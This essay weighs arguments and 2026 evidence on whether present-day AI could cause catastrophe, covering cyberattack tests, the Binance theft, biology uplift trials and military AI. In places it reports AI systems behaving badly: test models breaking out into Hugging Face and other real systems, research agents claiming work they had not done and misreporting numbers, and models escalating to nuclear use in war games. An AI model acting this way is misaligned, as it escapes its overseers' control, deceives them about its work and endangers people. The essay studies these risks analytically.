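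High stakes slow the process further. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could expand testing on real roads only as quickly as safety allowed. Test scores don't reflect this difference. OpenAI's GPT-4 model reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but preparing a legal filing takes judgement that an exam with fixed answers cannot measure.

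Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done while using it.

Slow diffusion gives people time to find faults while the stakes are low. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

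### Accidents, races and misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies that build and deploy AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents. In their view, most have commercial reasons to do so, and regulation can deal with the rest. They say this could fail if competition makes companies careless or if one company becomes so large that its mistakes harm everyone. For example, a faulty agent that controlled almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale.

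Competition has made many industries unsafe, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, and regulation helped by making companies pay for the harm they caused. With self-driving cars, safety and commercial success have gone together. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence. Social media companies faced less pressure to prevent harm because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media, so their optimism about accidents does not extend to every use.

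They also doubt that countries will race to use unsafe AI, since most accidents would happen at home. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race for nuclear power. However, they exclude military AI from their analysis because much of it is classified and it raises different problems. This is a large omission in an argument about catastrophe, since AI-assisted warfare is one of the three main kinds of risk in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review.

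They argue that training AI models to refuse dangerous requests cannot be the main defence against misuse, because a model usually lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or may be trying to steal passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

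Slow diffusion of AI does not protect against misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change how they work. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, so one can accept everything they say about the economy and still expect a catastrophic attack. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom they were replying, agreed with them about jobs and was far more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

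### Is misalignment a speculative risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In this scenario, an advanced system does enormous harm by acting against the intentions of its developer or user. They call a risk speculative if we do not know whether it is zero and further research could tell us. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative in this sense, because no comparable measurement could settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard even a system that behaves well only until it has enough power as an engineering problem, because developers can inspect its internals and use other AI to detect deception.

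The longest published reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. The group objects that nuclear war fits the definition too, since finding out what a leader plans to do could settle much of the uncertainty about it. Forecasters on Metaculus also disagree about the chance of a nuclear war before 2050, with the middle half of their estimates running from 16 to 40 per cent. The objection seems right. Nuclear war and misalignment differ in how much we know about them, but not enough to justify setting one aside. Research can reduce the uncertainty about misalignment, but this helps only if the results come before the danger.

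Narayanan and Kapoor decline to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is neither a record of similar events nor a precise model to base an estimate on. So they give no value for c, the chance that transformative AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives, and they do not say that present-day AI is more likely to cause one. They think that if AI is a normal technology, harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of trust matter more than catastrophes. A reader could agree with them that risk arises from how people use AI and still think that most catastrophic risk will come from how people use future systems.

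### Resilience or restriction

If the danger comes from use, it makes sense to strengthen whatever an attack or a fault would damage. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and adapt to it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI by requiring licences, controlling exports or banning open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

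Kapoor and Narayanan first object that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce. Many organisations know how to build capable models, and training costs keep falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures. The two also point out that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

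The other objection is that restricting models concentrates risk. If most applications rely on a few permitted models, a flaw in one model exposes every application that uses it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. A country that relied on keeping a model secret would also be unprepared if someone stole it.

Kapoor and Narayanan take cybersecurity as a precedent. Automated tools that anyone could download were able to find software flaws on a superhuman scale long before language models could. Software makers used the same tools to check their own products, to which they had better access than any attacker. But Kapoor and Narayanan think the early internet was unsafe, since teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk this time. They therefore want public money to test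 and repair such systems, and better screening of orders for synthetic biological materials.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues against wide access to powerful AI, because terrorists and hostile states can then get it too. Even a system with no obvious harmful use can be dangerous if it helps people do AI research, because more groups can then develop the most advanced systems and a coordinated pause becomes harder. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that openness could make a superintelligence harder to control. Their preference for openness therefore depends on whether capable systems can seize power. Wider access makes matters worse if they can, but otherwise concentrating AI in a few companies may be the greater mistake.

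Both sides could support reporting serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening hospitals' defences. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that testing a model before release can be useful if it gives defenders a head start. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that their case against drastic restrictions does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

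### Predictions and evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor made several predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI will spread slowly in work where errors are costly | Hospitals, courts or banks quickly hand important decisions to AI |
| Economic effects will be gradual | AI automates a large part of the economy at about the same time |
| AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting political events | A system consistently beats expert teams that have simple software |
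| AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | A system reliably talks people into serious sacrifices that skilled humans cannot |
| AI research will become automated gradually | Progress jumps suddenly once AI can improve itself |

People dispute the first prediction because they measure adoption differently. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many doctors who use AI do so for mundane tasks such as transcribing notes. In the survey they cite, only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. For catastrophic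 risk, the important quantity is how much authority people give AI. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has given it very little authority, so even the higher figures would not refute the prediction.

The economic evidence from 2026 fits more easily with gradual change. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson found average growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. But hiring can fall in a few occupations without changing national averages much, and those averages would probably look much the same shortly before a rapid transformation.

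The AI Futures Project sees no reason to think that the best human performance so far in forecasting and persuasion is near the limit of what is possible. Forecasters improved a great deal after researchers began to study their methods in the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this supports their own view, because people improve as their tools do. Their prediction about persuasion covers only getting people to act against their own interests. A chatbot that raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers would not refute it, since people often give willingly. But an AI system seeking power might not need anyone to act against their own interests, because it could offer to pay them.

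The clearest 2026 figures on adoption by firms come from the AI companies and show how quickly some organisations can change. Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

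### The developer as first user

The AI Futures Project's main reply is that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI has an effect, so we can learn little about that speed from cautious adopters such as hospitals. In its scenario, only the AI companies, the government and the military need to adopt AI quickly. The companies can use a new model as soon as it works, and they face little regulation. If the model speeds up their research, they can build and use a better one while the rest of the economy is still learning to use the first. Once they have a superintelligence, they can use it to overcome obstacles outside the company, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

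Recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI, would not have to wait for slow diffusion, but that does not by itself show that a capable system can acquire power. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems, because many of them lie outside the systems. A model that redesigns itself overnight still needs results from slow experiments and permission to act. They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

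The two sides also disagree about whether ordinary defences would be enough. The AI Futures Project compares the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend to good passwords, which stop ordinary criminals but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Intelligence agencies guard against hostile agents but also try to make sure that their own agents are loyal, and the group thinks that AI developers will have to do the same. The comparison is fair if future systems have abilities like Mossad's, but it is not evidence that they will.

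OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, which is a small counterexample to the claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI and not while they develop it. Better containment, the kind of remedy Narayanan and Kapoor favour, might have stopped the models, but the harm occurred without anyone releasing them.

### The missing quadrant

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026, when they announced a new research organisation. They chart views about AI on two axes, how seriously a person takes its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that limit its effects. People who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle score high on the first axis and low on the second. Those who want to protect existing professions and institutions from disruption score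 low on the first and high on the second. Kapoor and colleagues want more work from people who score high on both.

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with medicine. An enthusiast may predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. They agree with the sceptic about the trials, but ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They similarly think institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

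The restatement keeps the central claim that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. It still treats resilience as the most neglected defence and alignment as one defence among several. Kapoor and colleagues now call AI "a transformative general-purpose technology", but this need not mean a change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The 2025 essay used similar words for electricity, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank below those revolutions. Their expectation of rapid gains in capability is not a reversal either, since Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that they expected slow effects even if capabilities advanced quickly.

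The larger change concerns automated AI research, which Narayanan and Kapoor gave little space in 2025 because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence. Measuring progress towards automated AI research is now the first of the new organisation's four lines of research, partly to provide early warning. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks.

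Their evidence includes *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as a recently published one. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the published technique's improvement. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents wrote 135 follow-ups to scientific papers. None of the follow-ups met all the conditions that the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agents claimed work they had not done or reported numbers that contradicted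 their own records.

These results suggest that the agents tested cannot fully automate research, but AI can still speed it up. According to Salvaggio, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models improved in one year as much as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. If agents later succeed at open-ended research as well, the bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe will have to restrain much more capable systems, and institutions will have less time to prepare for each one.

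## Could AI now in use cause a catastrophe directly?

Slow adoption of AI does little to lower d, the chance that present-day AI causes a catastrophe, because attackers can use AI before it is widely adopted. People who think d is substantial are usually thinking of cyberattacks, biological weapons or war. Released systems have produced alarming results in tests relevant to all three, though the recorded harm is much smaller than one might expect from those results.

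### Breaking into a company network

The clearest evidence on cyberattacks comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weak path built in for models to find, so a model had to find a way in that the designers had missed.

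The institute tested three OpenAI models on it, and Constantin (2026) reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78 per cent on this network. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen on its test networks before. Progress had also been fast. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

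Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes three ways the test was easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

The lack of a security team in the tests probably matters most. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, long enough for an alert team to notice an intruder and disconnect the machines it had reached. The AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its test networks lack active defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so nobody knows how well a model would do if it had to avoid detection. The models' head start is less reassuring, because real attackers often begin with a stolen password.

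The institute's abstract, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), cautions that the results do not reflect public use, since they show what customers could do only if they got round the safeguards. That protection may not last, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. In 2025 the institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models. It has since measured a smaller gap, but warns that open-weight models may not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly. If open-weight models caught up within ten months, anyone could download one with these abilities by about September 2027.

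OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the institute thinks its results support the rating. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when told only the goal. Tests on real products suggest that models could still improve some way beyond that threshold. The security firm Irregular set GPT-6 Astra challenges involving real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy ones, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite".

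### More flaws, and more attacks

By mid-November 2026 researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent. Because the total has doubled, that steady share amounts to about 1,400 exploited flaws, roughly twice the previous year's number. Still, attackers do not seem to have found a use for most of the flaws AI finds.

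The flaws found in October in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, show how a disaster might start and why it might not. Security researchers reported two critical flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Word had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others limited access to their sites for fear that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs. Five days later, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. The people who found the flaws had told the developers first, and the outcome might have been much worse if a criminal group had run the same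 audit.

Attacks that use AI have nevertheless become more common. In September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers use software originally written for security testing, which directs an AI model to probe a target. They run it with cheap open models or buy access to models from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, in an attack on the European Commission in October.

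The NCSC's description of these attacks does not suggest an imminent catastrophe. None of the weaknesses were new, the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The tools also generate so much network activity that defenders can easily detect them, although the agency warns that later versions may be stealthier. Their advantages are speed, persistence and cost. For example, an AI agent might take minutes to find a forgotten key that could otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

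This evidence supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, since ordinary defences still work against the attacks seen so far. It gives less support to their hope that defenders will gain as much from AI as attackers do. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to gain more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. A hospital harms its own patients if its defensive agent crashes the network, while an attacker loses little by crashing a target's. The agency's head expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*.

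Even a successful attack on infrastructure would have to be extraordinarily large to reach the higher thresholds. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, a Russian worm that spread worldwide in 2017, at about $10 billion. It remains one of the costliest cyberattacks on record, but its damage was a thousandth of the $10 trillion threshold. An attack that killed more than 50 people, for instance by disabling hospitals during a heatwave, would not have to be nearly as large.

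### AI's part in the Binance theft

The largest recent loss in which AI played any part was the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea, as Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, but North Korea denied it.

According to Binance's own account, summarised by Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the attackers prepared for five months. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that they had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned whom he worked with. In September they approached a colleague who was looking for a job, interviewed him for a post at a fake company, and sent him a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used the colleague's computer and one of Binance's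 internal AI tools to take over the systems of two more developers. Nine days later they ran a script with stolen credentials and began emptying the wallets.

How much AI mattered in this theft is open to dispute. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, the head of a security company, said that all the other steps were classic techniques that didn't need an AI model. In his view, the novelty was that the victim had AI, not the attacker. Other security experts warn that groups like this one may be using AI in their thefts, but that is not evidence about this theft.

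Segal's reading fits Binance's account best and points to a risk that tests such as Zero Energy do not measure. The institute tested how well a model attacks a network, whereas the thieves used access that a company had given its own AI tool, which did not need to be especially capable. Narrower permissions, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, might have helped, though attackers who already controlled an engineer's laptop may well have found another way.

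### Can a chatbot help a novice make a virus?

A small group could most plausibly kill millions with a contagious pathogen, because it spreads without further effort from the attacker. AI models score well on written tests of biological knowledge, and better than experts on some. But someone who can explain a laboratory procedure may be unable to carry it out.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the largest public trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them access to the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology requests switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that modelled producing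 a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the central set of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded in either group that the trial cannot rule out AI more than doubling a novice's chances. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A trial would need roughly 600 participants to reliably detect a doubling of such a low success rate.

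In the same trial, however, the group using AI did better at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. On the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

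Participants found the models less useful than they had hoped. Those with AI grew less convinced that it was helping, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for some tasks, but often got the specifics wrong in a task that required design.

The effect seems much larger for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave written and multiple-choice questions to ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and coding tasks to 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two studies are compatible if lack of hands-on skill is a bigger obstacle than lack of knowledge.

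It is hard to judge how far either result applies to a real attacker. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones are now available. They studied novices, but a person with some training might gain more from AI because they can tell when its advice is wrong. On the other hand, their participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials to order from. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials without attracting attention, and causing a pandemic takes much more than producing a virus in a laboratory. No publicly known biological attack has involved help from an AI model.

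The trial's estimates give a rough sense of scale. Suppose that without AI the chance of a deliberate pandemic killing 10 million people is 0.5 per cent over ten years, and that AI raises an attacker's chances as much as it seemed to raise a novice's. Multiplying the 0.5 per cent by 1.42 adds about 0.2 percentage points, and multiplying it by 2.62 adds about 0.8. The larger increase is about four-fifths of the 1 per cent used for d in the earlier comparison. But the 0.5 per cent starting figure is invented, and if the true one is ten times lower, so is AI's contribution.

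### Autonomous weapons and nuclear advice

Developers try to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks or biological attacks. Such safeguards are mostly irrelevant to military AI, because armed forces use it to do harm more effectively. The limits on that harm come from the decisions of commanders and political leaders.

Partly autonomous weapons are already in use. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes drones that steer themselves to a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. According to Bondar, this raises the share of attacks that hit from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A person still usually chooses the target, and Ukraine has not achieved full autonomy. Even if 80 per cent of drones hit and each hit killed one person, killing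 10 million people would take more than 12 million drones. Only a state at war could manage that, and a state with such resources has other ways to kill on that scale.

AI can do more harm when it helps to choose the targets. For a 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent only about 20 seconds checking a name before authorising a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If those figures are right, it wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

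Military AI could most easily pass the threshold of 10 million deaths through nuclear war. No government is known to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the leaders of the United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision. But an official could follow that rule and still ask an AI model what to do.

The advice might depend heavily on which model the official asked. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Three models (Qwen2 72B, the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro) recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven treated countries differently, and often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

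In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to give way, even when losing badly. Threats provoked retaliation more often than compliance.

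These results are a good reason to keep such models away from nuclear decisions, but they are weak evidence about the chance of war. A game has no real consequences, and a model may play it as if writing fiction. Payne also let the models make the decisions, whereas in a real crisis a frightened official would compare the model's advice with that of generals and diplomats, and nobody knows how much weight the official would give it.

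The baseline risk of nuclear war makes even a small influence from AI worth considering. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance over ten years of a nuclear war that kills 10 million people. If AI advice made such a war 5 per cent more likely, it would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk. To account for all of a 1 per cent d, it would have to make the war 50 per cent more likely, which seems a large effect for advice to have. AI might also lower the risk, for example by helping officers to recognise a false alarm.

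### The largest harms so far

No recorded harm comes close to the threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion, let alone the existential one. Whether any has reached California's legal threshold depends on whether we consider AI's part in the harm as well as its size.

| Case | Size of harm | Legal threshold | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance theft | $6.3 billion stolen | Large enough, but people directed the attack | About 1,600 times too small |
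| Break-in at Hugging Face | No reported deaths | The right kind of event, but not large enough | Nowhere near |
| AI-assisted biological attack | None known | Not reached | Not reached |
| AI-assisted targeting in Gaza | An unknown part of more than 70,000 deaths | Probably large enough in total, but the law counts single incidents involving frontier models | About 140 times too small, even if AI had caused every death |

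Constantin noted that by 3 November, investigators and companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the money stolen from Binance. The remaining loss is still more than three times the figure in the law, but the theft falls outside the law's definition because the thieves were in charge throughout.

In the Hugging Face incident the models did act on their own, but the harm was far smaller. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Some of these cases involved unreleased models, and those do not count towards d. AI has played a minor part in very large harms, but in every known incident where it played the leading part, the harm was small. Nothing about today's systems rules out AI playing the leading part in a very large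 harm, and Zero Energy suggests that this has become easier.

The record is also incomplete. The NCSC can recognise the current attacks because the programs produce a lot of detectable activity, and it would have more trouble spotting one that produced less. Armed forces rarely publish how they chose a target. A person who asked a chatbot for help with a poison and then failed would probably not appear in any record.

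### What four clean years can tell us

Suppose that the record is complete and that AI in public use has caused no catastrophe, at the threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion, in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It is tempting to conclude that the risk must be small. To see how much the record supports this, assume that catastrophes happen independently at an average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in t years is then:

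P(no events) = e^(−rt)

If catastrophes occur independently at a constant average rate of r a year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt). The highest rate compatible with no catastrophes, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent, so rt is about 3. For a four-year record, r is therefore 0.75 a year, or an average of three catastrophes every four years.

| True average rate | Chance of four clean years |
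|---|---|
| One in 1,000 years | 99.6% |
| One in 100 years | 96% |
| One in 10 years | 67% |
| One in 4 years | 37% |
| Three in 4 years | 5% |

Nobody seriously proposes a rate of 0.75 a year, but the record is too short to distinguish between the rates that people do propose. If d is 1 per cent over ten years, the rate is about one catastrophe in 1,000 years, and it would take about 3,000 years without one to rule out any higher rate. People who put d at 10 per cent or at 0.1 per cent would all have expected the last four years to pass without a catastrophe.

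The absence of a catastrophe so far is evidence against the view that disasters would follow quickly. Suppose someone in 2022 thought two rates equally likely, an average of one catastrophe every two years or one every hundred. Four years without a catastrophe would occur 14 per cent of the time at the higher rate and 96 per cent of the time at the lower, so this person should now give the higher rate a probability of about one in eight.

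The calculation also generously assumes that the rate has stayed constant. The chatbots of 2022 could not have broken into Zero Energy, so the absence of catastrophes from them is little evidence about systems that can. GPT-6.2 Astra has been on sale for about three weeks. At the same confidence level, three weeks without a catastrophe is consistent with a rate as high as one a week.

When a record contains no large events, disaster researchers often extrapolate from smaller ones. If a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, one theft of $6.3 billion in four years implies a loss of $10 trillion about once in 6,300 years, or a 0.16 per cent chance per decade. But the frequency of losses may fall more slowly as their size increases. If a loss ten times as large is only about three times as rare, the chance per decade is about 6 per cent, more than the 5 per cent from transformative AI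 in the first case of the earlier comparison.

Both figures are probably too high, because they attribute to AI the full amount of a theft in which it played a small part. No single exchange holds $10 trillion, so a loss that large would need another cause, perhaps a flaw in software that most of the world's companies use. PHP had two such flaws in October. The number of thefts from exchanges is little help in estimating how often attackers will find the next such flaw before the software's developers do.

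## Could smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

A catastrophe could also begin with something unrelated to AI, such as a natural pandemic or a border clash, and turn out worse because of damage AI had already done. The estimates of d so far leave out such cases because they cover only disasters that AI helps to cause directly. Some researchers argue for this indirect route by treating present-day AI as a risk factor for familiar dangers. Others think AI's ordinary harms could combine until society collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

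### From rivalry to nuclear war

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A common example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity's prospects by itself but could push countries to build or use nuclear and biological weapons.

One of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paths to catastrophe begins with the rivalry between the United States and China. An official American commission warned that AI threatened the country's technological lead. They point out that such warnings can do damage whether or not they are right, because they encourage governments to think they are in a race. A race makes governments less willing to cooperate, gives developers a reason to neglect safety, and draws money into autonomous weapons. AI may also help each country steal the other's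 secrets or protect its own, which could make a nuclear first strike more tempting. The resulting war could cause a nuclear winter and widespread famine.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen put no numbers on these steps. Suppose again that the chance of a nuclear war killing 10 million people is 2 per cent over ten years. An AI arms race that made this war a quarter more likely would add 0.5 percentage points to the risk, half of the 1 per cent used for d. It is hard to believe that a chatbot's advice to an official could raise the risk that much, but a decade of hostility between nuclear powers more plausibly could.

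Much of that hostility concerns AI that doesn't exist yet. Governments compete over chips and laboratories partly because of what they expect future systems to do, so it is unclear whether to attribute the added risk to present-day or transformative AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people bring about because they expect very advanced AI, whether or not it arrives. For example, a war over a superintelligence that was never built would be a catastrophe due to AI, even if no AI system had done anything dangerous.

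AI could also contribute to a catastrophe by making public information less reliable. Social media companies design AI to show each person posts that will keep them on the site. Angry posts do this well, so the software promotes them. Users become more polarised and see more false claims. The politicians they elect find it harder to compromise, and laws to deal with major dangers stall. In a pandemic, fewer people may trust officials enough to wear masks or accept a vaccine.

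All of this could happen with the AI of 2022. But polarisation has many causes, and people spread rumours about epidemics long before computers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also chose not to weigh AI's benefits, such as help in responding to the same dangers. So even if every path they describe is possible, we still wouldn't know whether present-day AI raises existential risk overall.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

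In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) treats AI's ordinary harms as a possible cause of collapse in their own right. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, in which one abrupt event such as an AI takeover settles the outcome, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

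Her method comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. It follows a disturbance through four stages. In a power grid, for example, a software error might shut down one power station. Neighbouring stations take on its load, so the disturbance spreads. Some of them overload and shut down too, which puts more load on the rest. Past a critical threshold, the whole grid fails, even though the original error was no bigger than others the grid had absorbed.

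Kasirzadeh applies the same reasoning to the economy, politics and the armed forces, where problems in one can spread to the others. For example, a government uses AI to watch its citizens, the citizens resist, and the government watches them more closely, which weakens democratic institutions. In her account of decisive risk, a single superintelligence disrupts everything it can reach, unchecked. In her account of accumulative risk, many ordinary systems each disrupt a few parts of society, and society becomes less able to correct the damage as it builds up.

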